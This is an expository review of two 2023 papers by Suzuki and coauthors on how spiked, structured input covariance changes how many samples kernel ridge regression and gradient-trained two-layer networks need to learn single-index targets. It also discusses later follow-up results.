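# Feature learning under spiked and structured input data: two 2023 papers by Taiji Suzuki and coauthors

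## Before 2023: learning one hidden direction from data without structure

In feature learning, a neural network adjusts its early layers during training to respond to the input properties that matter for the task. Theorists mostly study this in small models, typically networks with one hidden layer trained on artificial Gaussian data, because they can prove how many training examples the process needs in that setting. Until 2023, most of these proofs assumed isotropic data, meaning inputs that vary equally in every direction. Real data are rarely isotropic. In images, for example, most of the variance is in low-frequency patterns, and the labels depend largely on the same patterns.

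Two companion papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 examined how such structure affects learning. *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* took inputs whose direction of highest variance is exactly the direction on which the target depends, and studied how large that variance must be for kernel methods and neural networks to learn the target from few examples. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* let the two directions match only partly, and showed that a common form of gradient training can fail on such data. Taiji Suzuki, Murat Erdogdu and Denny Wu wrote both papers, the first with Jimmy Ba and Zhichao Wang and the second with Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini.

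### The target and its information exponent

Both papers use the same kind of target, a single-index model. The input x is a vector with d coordinates, and the label is

y = g(⟨u, x⟩) + noise,

where u is a unit vector, the target direction, and g is a function of one variable, the link function. The learner knows neither. If d is 1000, the input varies in a thousand independent directions and only one of them affects the label.

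How hard g is to learn depends on its Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials are h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. They are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that the product of two different ones averages to zero and the square of each averages to one. Any link function with finite variance is a sum α₀h₀ + α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, and the information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. If g is a polynomial of degree p, k is at most p.

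So h₃ has k = 3, h₂ + h₃ has k = 2 and h₁ + h₃ has k = 1, although all three are cubics. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), where they point out that subtracting 3z from z³ raises it from 1 to 3, because this removes the multiple of h₁ that z³ contains.

### Signal against noise in the gradient

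Why should the lowest degree matter so much? Consider one neuron with weight vector w and activation function σ, so that its output is σ(⟨w, x⟩). If the network's output is close to zero at the start, the gradient of the squared error with respect to w is, up to sign and scale, the average of y σ′(⟨w, x⟩) x. For Gaussian inputs, an integration by parts known as Stein's lemma splits this average into a multiple of w, which carries no news about the target, and a multiple of u. The multiple of u is a power series in the overlap ⟨w, u⟩:

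c₁ + c₂⟨w, u⟩ + c₃⟨w, u⟩² + …

Each cⱼ is proportional to the product of the degree-j Hermite coefficients of the activation and the link function. All terms before cₖ therefore vanish, and if the activation also has a degree-k component, the signal is of order ⟨w, u⟩^(k−1).

A random unit vector in d dimensions overlaps any fixed direction by only about d^(−1/2). The signal at a random start is then about d^(−(k−1)/2). Against it stands sampling error. As Wu, in *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data*, sets out, an average over n examples misses the true gradient by about √(d/n). The signal emerges once

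√(d/n) < d^(−(k−1)/2), that is, once n exceeds about d^k.

With d = 1000, the initial overlap is about 0.03. Ignoring constants, learning takes on the order of a thousand examples for a link with k = 1, a million for k = 2 and a billion for k = 3.

This calculation gives a number of examples that is sufficient for full-batch training, in which each gradient is an average over the whole training set. For k of 3 or more, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues credit the corresponding theorem to Bietti, Bruna, Sanford and Song. In 2022, those four proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, learns from about d^k examples. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) adds that their proof used a specialised network whose neurons were all constrained to share a single direction.

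Online gradient descent takes one step per example and then discards the example. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that it needs about d examples when k = 1, about d log d when k = 2 and about d^(k−1) when k is 3 or more, up to further logarithmic factors. They also proved that, with suitably small steps, this algorithm cannot succeed with fewer. They track the overlap m between the neuron and the target direction. Each step of size δ/d adds about (δ/d)m^(k−1) to m, so for k above 2, m takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps to grow from d^(−1/2) to a sizeable value. Larger steps reduce this number but let sampling noise accumulate. Keeping the noise below the initial overlap requires δ to be at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. Substituting that value into the number of steps and setting the result equal to n gives n ≈ d^(k−1).

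When k is at least 2, online descent uses nearly all of its data to reach a sizeable overlap with the hidden direction, and the share it uses after that tends to zero as d grows. In simulations with d = 3000 and the link z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues ran online descent on 90 million examples from a random start, and it used most of them to find the direction. Runs that began with an overlap of 0.5 converged rapidly with 1.5 million examples.

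Their theorem covers a version of the algorithm that keeps w on the unit sphere. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound of roughly d^(k−1) steps to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without requiring the sphere or very small steps. The number of steps still depends as much on the training method as on the target. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) notes that smoothing the objective reduces this number to about d^(k/2), and that methods able to reuse examples can reduce it further. The problem therefore does not inherently require d^k examples.

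### Kernel ridge regression and the cost of a fixed similarity

The standard point of comparison is kernel ridge regression, which learns no features. The user chooses a similarity function, or kernel, before training, such as K(x, x′) = φ(⟨x, x′⟩/d) with φ smooth. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs, and training changes only the weights. These are (**K** + λI)⁻¹**y**, where **K** is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, **y** is the vector of labels and λ > 0 penalises complicated fits.

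A kernel of this form is rotationally invariant, so it treats all directions alike. To fit a cubic function of one unknown direction, the method in effect has to fit a general cubic in all d coordinates, which has about 167 million terms of degree three when d = 1000. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version of this limit in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin at both ends, no method with a rotationally invariant kernel does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel ridge regression does as well as that polynomial. The result holds for each individual target rather than only for the worst one, so having an easy link function does not avoid this limit. A polynomial target of degree p therefore needs about d^p examples, whatever its information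 exponent.

The orders of magnitude for the three cubic links on isotropic data, up to further logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Link function | Degree p | Exponent k | Kernel ridge regression | Full-batch gradient training | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 3 | 3 | d³ | d³ | d² |
| h₂ + h₃ | 3 | 2 | d³ | d² | d log d |
| h₁ + h₃ | 3 | 1 | d³ | d | d |

Much of the theory assumes the proportional regime, where n and d grow to infinity at a fixed ratio, say five examples per dimension. In this regime, kernel ridge regression can learn only linear functions of the input. On h₁ + h₃, it at best recovers the h₁ part and leaves half of the target's variance unexplained. On h₃ alone, it does no better than predicting zero. For gradient training, the sample count d^k is proportional to d only if k = 1.

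### What one gradient step does

Five of the same researchers and Greg Yang studied the case k = 1 in an earlier paper, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022). They trained the first layer of a network with N neurons for one gradient step on isotropic data, then fitted the second layer by ridge regression on fresh examples. N grew in proportion to n and d.

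They found that the gradient of the whole first layer is almost a matrix of rank one. Every neuron moves along the same vector, the average of label times input over the training set, by an amount proportional to its own second-layer weight. For large n that average points along u, with a length equal to the target's degree-one Hermite coefficient. The step therefore leaves the bulk of the weight matrix's singular values where they were and may add one isolated value, a spike, whose singular vector is partly aligned with the target direction. In Ba and colleagues' theorem the spike appears when

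η a₁ √(b₁² + ‖g‖² d/n) > (N/d)^(1/4),

where η is the learning rate, a₁ and b₁ are the degree-one coefficients of the activation and the link function, and ‖g‖² is the average of the squared target. If k is 2 or more, b₁ is zero and the common vector is noise.

Alignment alone does not make a nonlinear target learnable. With a learning rate that stays constant as the network widens, the step always improves on the untrained network, but the trained features behave like a noisy linear model and cannot beat the best linear predictor. With a learning rate of order √N, the step changes the weights by as much as their initial size, and the trained features can beat the best linear predictor for some targets. Ba and colleagues bounded the error in terms of a number τ, the average squared difference between g(ξ₁) and the average of σ(cξ₁ + ξ₂) over ξ₂, minimized over c. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent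 standard normal variables. When the activation σ and the link g are both the error function erf, c = √3 makes the two expressions equal, so τ is zero and the prediction error falls as d/n. A kernel method with the same data would still learn only the linear part of the target.

The guarantee holds only for favourable pairs of activation and link, and Ba and colleagues expected most targets to take more than one step. Around the same time, several groups showed that gradient-trained networks can learn nonlinear targets in the proportional regime, but again only for k = 1. This restriction excludes phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from the squares of its measurements, because its link is z² and has k = 2.

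### Putting the spike into the data

There is another place to look for help. Ba and colleagues remarked in 2022 that a strong low-dimensional component in the inputs can let even an untrained first layer fit a nonlinear target, much as a large step on the weights does. The simplest model of such a component is a spiked covariance:

x ~ N(0, I + θμμᵀ), with θ of order d^β.

Here the unit vector μ is the spike direction. The inputs have variance 1 + θ along μ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the spike grows with the dimension d. With d = 1000 and β = 1/2, the variance along the spike is about 33 times that in any perpendicular direction, but only about 3% of the total variance.

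This definition does not relate μ to the target direction u, but common statistical practice gives a reason to expect a connection. Analysts routinely use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the inputs vary most, and discard the rest before fitting a model. This works only because high-variance directions are often good predictors of the label. Ba and colleagues therefore set u = μ. They acknowledge that one could then solve the problem by running principal component analysis first, but they study what kernel methods and networks do without it.

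Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, had already worked out much of the kernel side. Their inputs have d₀ signal directions with variance v and variance 1 elsewhere, and the target depends on the signal directions only. They showed that the dimension governing kernel ridge regression is not d but an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/v),

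and that learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples. The ratio d/v is roughly the total variance measured in units of the variance along one signal direction. Take d = 1024, sixteen signal directions and v = 16. The effective dimension is 64, and a cubic needs on the order of 64³, or 260,000, examples instead of about a billion. Once v passes 64 the effective dimension stops at sixteen, and the kernel method performs as if someone had told it the signal directions in advance. For a single spike of size d^β the same formula gives an effective dimension of order d^(1−β).

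This partly explained why kernels rival networks on some image tasks, even though theory for isotropic data predicts that they do much worse. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, kernel methods and a two-layer network reached comparable accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies, which makes the inputs more nearly isotropic. As the noise grew, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell much faster than that of the network. The experiment supports the mechanism qualitatively, but the researchers acknowledge that their linear model of signal directions is a highly stylised description of images.

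Their theory is much weaker for networks. It bounds the error of the best network of a given width, and that error does not depend on v. It does not establish that gradient descent would find such a network, or how many examples that would take. It also requires the number of signal directions to grow with d, which excludes a single spike in the proportional regime. In their simulations, the test error of trained networks rose as v fell, though more slowly than the kernel's. This suggested that leaving training out of the theory mattered, but they left the reason for the rise to further study.

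## 2023: how large the spike must be when it points at the target

In the first paper, where u = μ, Ba and colleagues keep the number of examples proportional to the dimension d. They ask how fast the spike size θ must grow with d for kernel ridge regression and a two-layer network to learn a polynomial link function of degree p and information exponent k. Kernel ridge regression needs θ to be about d^(1−1/p). For a two-layer network whose first layer takes a single gradient step, about d^(1−1/k) is enough. Since k is at most p, the network's threshold is never higher than that of kernel ridge regression, and it is often much lower.

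The labels are y = g(z), with z = ⟨u, x⟩/√(1 + θ). Dividing by √(1 + θ) keeps the variance of z at one, so a larger spike changes the inputs but not the distribution of the labels. Ba and colleagues count a target as learned if the error on new inputs falls below any chosen level once n/d is large enough.

### The kernel learns one degree at a time

Their theorem on kernels covers β strictly between 1 − 1/ℓ and 1 − 1/(ℓ+1), for a whole number ℓ. In that range, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ and nothing beyond it, so its error converges to the variance of the higher-degree part. With β below 1/2, it learns only the linear part, as on isotropic data. Between 1/2 and 2/3 it also learns the quadratic part, and between 2/3 and 3/4 the cubic part. Learning a polynomial of degree ten requires β above 0.9.

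One calculation explains these steps. The kernel is a smooth function of ⟨x, x′⟩/d, and the spike contributes about θzz′/d to that quantity. The degree-ℓ term in the kernel's Taylor series therefore contains a constant times

(θ/d)^ℓ · z^ℓ · z′^ℓ.

Over the whole training set, this is a matrix of rank one whose single nonzero eigenvalue is of order n(θ/d)^ℓ. Ridge regression recovers a component with eigenvalue Λ up to a factor Λ/(Λ + λ′). Here λ′ is of constant order and consists of the ridge penalty plus a contribution from the kernel's higher-degree terms, which act almost like an extra penalty. If Λ grows with d, the method recovers the component fully, and if Λ shrinks, the method misses it. With n proportional to d and θ of order d^β,

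n(θ/d)^ℓ ≈ d^(1 − ℓ(1−β)),

which grows when β is above 1 − 1/ℓ and shrinks when β is below it.

### Training the network

The network has N neurons with the ReLU activation σ(t) = max(t, 0), and its output is

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ).

All weights and biases start at random Gaussian values, with the second-layer weights aᵢ small enough to keep the output near zero. The width N needs to grow only as a small power of d, so the network has barely more parameters than training examples, whereas the kernel method must store n² similarities.

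Training starts with one gradient step on the first layer, using n examples and a learning rate slightly above √N. When the spike is large enough, this step moves most neurons almost exactly along u or −u. The neurons' random starting weights are negligible compared with the step.

The procedure then divides each neuron's weights by the root mean square of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ over the training set. Otherwise a neuron that had turned towards the spike would receive very large inputs. After the rescaling, wᵢ is close to ±u/√(1 + θ), and the neuron computes approximately σ(±z + bᵢ).

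Finally, ridge regression fits the second-layer weights on n fresh examples, so that the new data are independent of the learned first layer. The neurons now point the right way, so the problem is one-dimensional. Each neuron computes a function of z that is zero on one side of a kink and linear on the other, and the random biases spread the kinks along the line. Weighted sums of these functions can approximate any polynomial, so the degree p does not appear in the network's threshold for the spike size.

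The random biases also give almost every neuron's activation a nonzero degree-k component, without which the gradient carries no signal. An unshifted ReLU has no such component when k is odd and at least 3.

### Why the network's threshold depends on k

Ba and colleagues prove that the error of this network tends to zero whenever β is above 1 − 1/k. The argument compares signal with noise in the first gradient, as on isotropic data, but the spike now strengthens the signal. Stein's lemma brings in the input covariance, and the multiple of u in the gradient becomes

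√(1 + θ) · (c₁ + c₂m + c₃m² + …), with m = √(1 + θ)⟨w, u⟩.

At a random start ⟨w, u⟩ is about d^(−1/2), so m is about √(θ/d). The first term that does not vanish is the one with m^(k−1), and the signal is of order

√θ · (θ/d)^((k−1)/2) = θ^(k/2) · d^(−(k−1)/2).

The spike increases the signal once through the factor in front, because the inputs are longer along u, and once more through each power of m, because u accounts for a larger share of the neuron's input. The sampling error is about √(d/n) for any spike size, up to logarithmic factors, which is constant in the proportional regime. The signal exceeds this error when θ^k > d^(k−1), or equivalently when θ > d^(1−1/k).

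For k = 1, any positive β is enough. Without a spike, the signal and noise are both of constant order, so one step at a fixed n/d only partly aligns the neurons. A spike that grows with d removes this limitation.

If n is not fixed, the same comparison gives n > (d/θ)^k for the network, where k is the lowest degree in the link, and the eigenvalue calculation gives n > (d/θ)^p for the kernel, where p is the highest. Both bounds therefore depend on the effective dimension d/θ instead of d.

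### An example with 10,000 dimensions

For example, the link h₂ + h₃ has k = 2 and p = 3. With d = n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the network's threshold is d^(1/2) = 100 and the kernel's is d^(2/3) ≈ 464. A spike of size θ = d^0.6 ≈ 251 lies between them and accounts for only about 2.4% of the total variance.

At this spike size, the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue of about 10,000 × 0.0251² ≈ 6.3 for the quadratic part of the target, h₂, and about 0.16 for the cubic part, h₃. The kernel method learns h₂ but misses h₃, which leaves at least half of the target's variance unexplained. In the network's first gradient, the signal is about 251/100 ≈ 2.5 and the noise is about 1. The neurons learn the target direction, and the second layer then fits h₂ and h₃ together.

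The effective dimension here is about 40, so the network needs roughly 40² = 1,600 examples and the kernel roughly 40³ = 64,000. The 10,000 available examples fall between the two. Replacing h₃ with h₁₀ would leave the network's spike-size threshold at 100 and raise the kernel's to about 4,000.

The values 6.3 and 0.16 are not far from one, so at this dimension the kernel would learn most of the quadratic part and a little of the cubic part. The theorem's clean separation appears only as d goes to infinity.

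### What the simulations show

Ba and colleagues tested four link functions, using five examples per dimension and averaging results over 50 runs. The kernel method used a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.01. The predicted thresholds are as follows.

| Link function | k | p | Kernel threshold | Network threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 2 | 2 | d^(1/2) | d^(1/2) |
| h₃ | 3 | 3 | d^(2/3) | d^(2/3) |
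| h₁ + h₃ | 1 | 3 | d^(2/3) | constant |
| h₂ + h₃ | 2 | 3 | d^(2/3) | d^(1/2) |

They plotted the results as heat maps, with dimension and spike size on logarithmic axes and darker colours for smaller errors. On h₂ and h₃ alone, the dark region begins along a line of the same slope for both methods. On the two mixed links, the network reaches small errors at spike sizes where the kernel method still fails. The boundaries follow the predicted lines in all eight maps. For the network, the theorem does not guarantee this, because it does not rule out success with smaller spikes.

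The maps are better evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for the exact exponents. When d increases tenfold, d^(1/2) grows by a factor of 3.2 and d^(2/3) by a factor of 4.6, and that difference is hard to see in a gradual change of colour.

### Limits of the comparison

When k is smaller than p, the theorems prove that the network succeeds and the kernel method fails for spikes between the two thresholds. When k equals p, they show no advantage for either method. They do not establish how the network performs when the spike is below d^(1−1/k). They also cover only a single step on the first layer, so longer training might work with a smaller spike.

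The thresholds also describe these two methods rather than the difficulty of the task. In the proportional regime, the leading principal component converges to μ whenever θ grows with d, however slowly. Principal component analysis followed by a one-dimensional fit, a shortcut that Ba and colleagues acknowledge, therefore works for every positive β, whatever k and p are. Like both theorems, this shortcut requires the spike to be fully aligned with the target.

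The labels contain no noise, but Ba and colleagues expect standard arguments to handle the extra error that noise would cause. Later work on kernels gives a formula for that error in a related setting.

### Covariances with many large directions

A single spike models real data only crudely, because real variances usually decline gradually from one direction to the next. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, studied inputs whose j-th largest variance is proportional to j^(−q). For q between 0 and 1, the effective dimension (the total variance divided by the largest) is of order d^(1−q), so q takes the place of β. They proved that the eigenvalues of an inner-product kernel are, up to constants, products of the input variances. For example, the eigenvalue for x₁²x₂ is of the order of the first variance squared times the second. The factor (θ/d)^ℓ in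 the spiked case is also such a product, with all ℓ factors taken from the spike.

The gain therefore depends on the target's direction. In their theorem, which holds for a specially constructed kernel, learning a quadratic function of the highest-variance coordinate takes slightly more than d^(2(1−q)) examples, while learning one of the lowest-variance coordinate takes about d², as on isotropic data. In simulations with d = 100 and q = 0.9, the error on a cubic target approached zero when the target used the first coordinate, but levelled off at the same value as for isotropic inputs when it used the last.

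Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, turned these bounds into exact asymptotic formulas for polynomial kernels and applied them to single-index models. If the target direction is the direction of highest variance, n = d^κ examples are enough to learn all degrees below κ/(1−q). Setting κ = 1 reproduces the steps that Ba and colleagues found, with q in place of β. If the target direction is random, degree m again takes about d^m examples. The single-index results assume that the error can be computed as if the kernel's eigenfunctions were Hermite polynomials, a conjecture that Rizzi and colleagues support numerically.

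Their formula differs from the 2023 theorem only in multiplying the missing part of the target by 1/(1 − τ). Here τ lies between 0 and 1 and, when n is proportional to d, falls to zero as n/d grows. The missing part acts like label noise, which the kernel method partly fits with the many low-variance directions. Ba and colleagues' inputs also have d − 1 such directions, so their expression for the error is probably accurate only when n/d is large. The extra factor does not affect the thresholds, because no part of the target is missing above them.

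Real label noise of variance s² adds s²τ/(1 − τ) to the error. This contribution peaks when n is of order d, d², d³ and so on, and the proportional regime is at the first peak. On isotropic data, each peak coincides with learning a new degree. With unequal variances, that degree is learned at smaller n if the target is well aligned, because the target uses only the few features with large eigenvalues. Most features of the same degree start to fit noise only at larger n.

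### Random features

Without its gradient step, the network in the 2023 paper would be a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. On isotropic data in the proportional regime, such models perform exactly like a linear model with added noise. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition…*, asked when a spike changes this. The answer depends on the largest correlation between any neuron's input and the target's argument z, which is about √(θ/d) under full alignment. As this correlation grows, the random features can match polynomial models of higher degree.

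Under full alignment, the proof guarantees linear behaviour if θ stays bounded, but this condition is not necessary. In simulations with d = 400, nonlinear features brought no gain until β passed about 0.4, close to the value of 1/2 at which the kernel theorem admits the quadratic part. The gain also depended on alignment. With θ = 20, it was negligible for overlaps up to 0.3 and clear above 0.6. The proof requires β below 1/2 and an odd activation function, though the simulations also agree with the predictions outside these conditions.

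A large, aligned spike does not help if the activation lacks the right component. Demir and Doğan found that when the link was ReLU, tanh features performed no better than the noisy linear model, because tanh has no degree-2 component and ReLU has no degree-3 component. They also compared random features with the linear model on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, mixing true labels with random ones. The random features' advantage grew with the share of true labels.

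### At the threshold itself

The 2023 paper is inconsistent about the boundary case, β = 1 − 1/p. Ba and colleagues call β ≥ 1 − 1/p necessary and sufficient for the kernel method in the abstract, but their corollary requires β > 1 − 1/p, and their analysis in the appendix excludes the exact values 1 − 1/ℓ. At the boundary, the eigenvalue n(θ/d)^p is proportional to n/d and neither grows nor shrinks with d. The method would probably recover a fraction of the degree-p part, and more of it as n/d increases. That may well be enough to count as learning under their definition, but they do not prove it.

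The related XOR problem shows such partial recovery for degree 2. Its inputs form four clusters, centred at r and −r along each of two perpendicular axes, and the label depends on which axis the cluster lies on. A quadratic function of the inputs separates the classes, but no linear function does. In 2021 Refinetti, Goldt, Krzakala and Zdeborová found, by a non-rigorous analysis, that a trained network solves this task with less separation between the clusters than random features need.

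*Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) examined the kernel matrix of random features on these data, with n proportional to d. When r² stays constant, none of the matrix's isolated eigenvectors carries information about the labels. When r² grows as √n (β = 1/2), an isolated eigenvector that partly overlaps with the labels can appear. This requires an activation with a degree-2 component and also depends on constants such as r²/√n and n/d. These results concern eigenvectors, not prediction error, but they match the boundary suggested by the eigenvalue calculation.

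Cranston and colleagues also kept r² constant and instead gave the random weights a rank-one component along one of the two axes. If this component is strong enough, an eigenvector that overlaps with the labels can appear again. A spike in the weights, which a gradient step produces, can therefore make up for a weak spike in the data.

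## 2023 to 2025: whether training must take account of the input covariance

In Ba and colleagues' one-step method, a spike along the target direction only helps. But Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues followed a single neuron throughout training and found that such a spike can prevent the neuron from ever aligning with the target.

### Failure on the unit sphere

The negative result concerns a ReLU neuron with output σ(⟨w, x⟩), trained on the squared loss by spherical gradient flow. This method keeps w at length one by removing the gradient's component along w. Theorists had adopted it for isotropic data, where the length of w does not affect the search for u. The method does not account for the input covariance.

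In the theorem, the link function has mean zero and k above 2, and the spike is fully aligned with the target. The spike size θ lies between a constant and order d^((k−2)/(k−1)), which is d^(2/3) for k = 4. The gradient is exact, as if computed from unlimited data. Even so, with probability at least 0.99 over the random start, the overlap ⟨w, u⟩ never exceeds order d^(−1/2), the level expected by chance.

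The reason appears when one expands the loss:

½E[(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − y)²] = ½E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)²] − E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)y] + ½E[y²].

The first term is half the mean squared prediction. On isotropic data, ⟨w, x⟩ has the same variance for every unit vector w, so this term is constant and has no effect. The middle term, the correlation, moves the neuron towards the target. The last term does not depend on w.

A spike in the input covariance makes the first term of the loss depend on the overlap ⟨w, u⟩ between the neuron's weight vector w and the spike direction u. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues divide all inputs by √(1 + θ), so the variance is 1 along u and 1/(1 + θ) in every perpendicular direction. The neuron's input then has variance (1 + θ⟨w, u⟩²)/(1 + θ), and for ReLU the first term of the loss is a quarter of that. This term grows with the size of the overlap, so its gradient pushes the overlap toward zero.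 For a large spike, the term's derivative with respect to the overlap is about ⟨w, u⟩/2.

At the start of training, the prediction is almost unrelated to the label, so shrinking the prediction reduces the loss. Because w has a fixed length, the prediction can shrink only if w turns away from the direction in which the inputs vary most, which is the target direction.

Against this push stands the pull of the correlation term, about cₖm^(k−1). Here m is again the overlap measured after rescaling by the input covariance, roughly √θ⟨w, u⟩ at the start. With ⟨w, u⟩ ≈ d^(−1/2) and constants ignored, the pull is (θ/d)^((k−1)/2) and the push is d^(−1/2). The push is larger when

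θ < d^((k−2)/(k−1)),

which is the theorem's threshold. As the overlap falls, the pull weakens faster than the push, so the neuron does not recover. For k = 2 both forces are proportional to the overlap and the outcome depends on constants, which is why the theorem requires k above 2.

For example, if d = 10,000 and k = 4, the threshold is about 464. With θ = 100, m starts near 0.1. If cₖ = 1, the pull is then 0.001 and the push is 0.005. With θ = 2,500, m starts near 0.5 and the pull rises to 0.125, while the push stays at 0.005.

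The theorem is most informative for even k, because for odd k of 3 or more, an unshifted ReLU has no leading gradient term moving the weights toward the target direction, even on isotropic data.

The exponent in the threshold also depends on the input scaling. Let ρ be the standard deviation of the neuron's input. Up to constants, the push exceeds the pull whenever ρ > m^(k−2). Dividing the inputs by √(1 + θ) makes ρ about 1/√θ. If the inputs kept their original scale, ρ would be about one, and by the same calculation the push would exceed the pull for every spike smaller than order d. The failure therefore depends more on the size of the neuron's initial output than on the particular power of d.

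Ba and colleagues' one-step method avoids the problem because its network's initial output is near zero and so contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The method also requires spikes above d^(1−1/k), which are larger than those in the theorem.

For spikes of order d, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that spherical gradient flow can succeed if the average of σ(z)g(z) exceeds 1/2. This condition is hard to meet when k is above 2. Almost all of ReLU's Hermite expansion lies in degrees 0 to 2, so the average is at most about 0.11 for a link function with variance one. To meet the condition, the link's standard deviation would have to exceed about 4.7.

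### Dividing by the standard deviation

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues divide the neuron's input by its standard deviation, so the output becomes σ(⟨w, x⟩/√(wᵀΣw)), where Σ is the input covariance. The argument of σ now has variance one for every w, so the mean squared prediction is constant again and only the correlation term affects training.

To describe the motion, let w̄ be the vector Σ^(1/2)w scaled to length one, and ū the same for u, so that m = ⟨w̄, ū⟩. With a step size proportional to wᵀΣw, the overlap obeys

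dm/dt = (cₖm^(k−1) + cₖ₊₁m^k + …) · ‖Σ^(1/2)(ū − m w̄)‖².

The second factor is never negative. If m starts above zero and the series in brackets stays positive, m rises towards one for any spike size and any alignment. For k above 2, this takes time at most of order m₀^(−(k−2)) divided by the smallest input variance. The series stays positive only for some pairs of link and activation, for instance when the link is hₖ with k even and the ReLU neuron's second-layer weight has the right sign, which happens half the time if the sign is chosen at random.

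The remedy resembles batch normalisation, a common component of practical networks. For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the input's mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Here the inputs have mean zero, and the standard deviation comes from a separate estimate of Σ. Ba and colleagues' method includes a similar rescaling, but only after the gradient step.

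The amount of data needed to estimate Σ depends on the activation. With a smooth activation, the n training inputs are enough, because the finite-sample algorithm leaves the mean squared prediction out of its gradient. Keeping that term would take about d² inputs. With ReLU, the proof needs a more accurate estimate, from about n² unlabelled inputs, or 100 million for 10,000 labelled examples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that unlabelled data are usually much more plentiful than labelled data, but few applications have about n² unlabelled inputs for n labelled ones. They prove that this many inputs is sufficient, but do not show that training fails with fewer.

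### Ordinary stochastic gradient descent

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) replied in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data with Vanilla Stochastic Gradient* that ordinary stochastic gradient descent finds the direction without constraining the weights or estimating the covariance. They train one ReLU neuron on one fresh example at a time, using the correlation loss 1 − yŷ, where ŷ is the prediction.

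They scale the inputs so that the largest variance is one. The trace of Σ, the sum of all the variances, is then the effective dimension. For k of 3 or more, their theorem states that m reaches a constant level, with probability tending to one, after slightly more than

T ≈ tr(Σ) · m₀^(−2(k−2))

examples. For k = 1 the number is about tr(Σ), and for k = 2 it is larger by a factor of log²(1/m₀).

The formula comes from balancing growth against noise, as Ben Arous and colleagues did for isotropic data, but with tr(Σ) in place of d and the actual m₀ in place of d^(−1/2). The proof is more complicated because the length of w is not fixed and affects the growth of m. Braun and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the neuron's input stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its starting value until m has become sizeable.

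For a fully aligned spike, tr(Σ) is about d/θ and m₀ is about √(θ/d), so T is about (d/θ)^(k−1). With d = 10,000, θ = 100 and k = 4, T is about 10⁶ examples, compared with 10¹² on isotropic data. At the same spike size, the neuron on the sphere fails even with unlimited data.

The theorem's main restriction is that the variance along the target direction must be a constant fraction of the largest variance. Isotropic data and a fully aligned spike satisfy this condition, but a growing spike whose overlap with the target shrinks with d does not. Such partial alignment is a large part of what Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study. Braun and colleagues suggest that estimating the covariance would be more efficient in that case.

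Braun and colleagues also assume that m₀ is positive and that a series similar to the one in the 2023 paper has the right sign. The link function must have mean zero, variance one and values between −1 and 1. Strictly, these conditions allow only functions that take the values −1 and 1, but they expect the proof to extend to links that grow like a polynomial. They prove that m reaches a constant level and only sketch the argument that it then approaches one.

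Their main simulation uses the link z² − 1 with d = 1000 and 40,000 examples. A fully aligned spike of size 6 raised the initial overlap and made learning markedly faster than on isotropic data. This supports the role of m₀ in the theorem, but the 2023 failure theorem does not apply to this link because it has k = 2.

In another simulation, ordinary and spherical stochastic gradient descent behave similarly. However, the spherical version uses the true covariance to project the gradient and rescale the weights. It therefore resembles the 2023 remedy, and the simulation does not test the method that fails.

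### The loss matters more than the sphere

Braun and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the 2023 failure, although they present it as a contrast. The push comes from the mean squared prediction, which the correlation loss does not contain.

One can check which change matters by making each separately. Suppose first that the neuron stays on the sphere but trains on the correlation loss. For a large, fully aligned spike and a link proportional to hₖ, the gradient formula of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then gives a force of about

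cₖm^(k−1) · (1 − (1 − 1/k)m²).

If cₖ is positive, this is positive for every m between zero and one, so the overlap grows without any normalisation.

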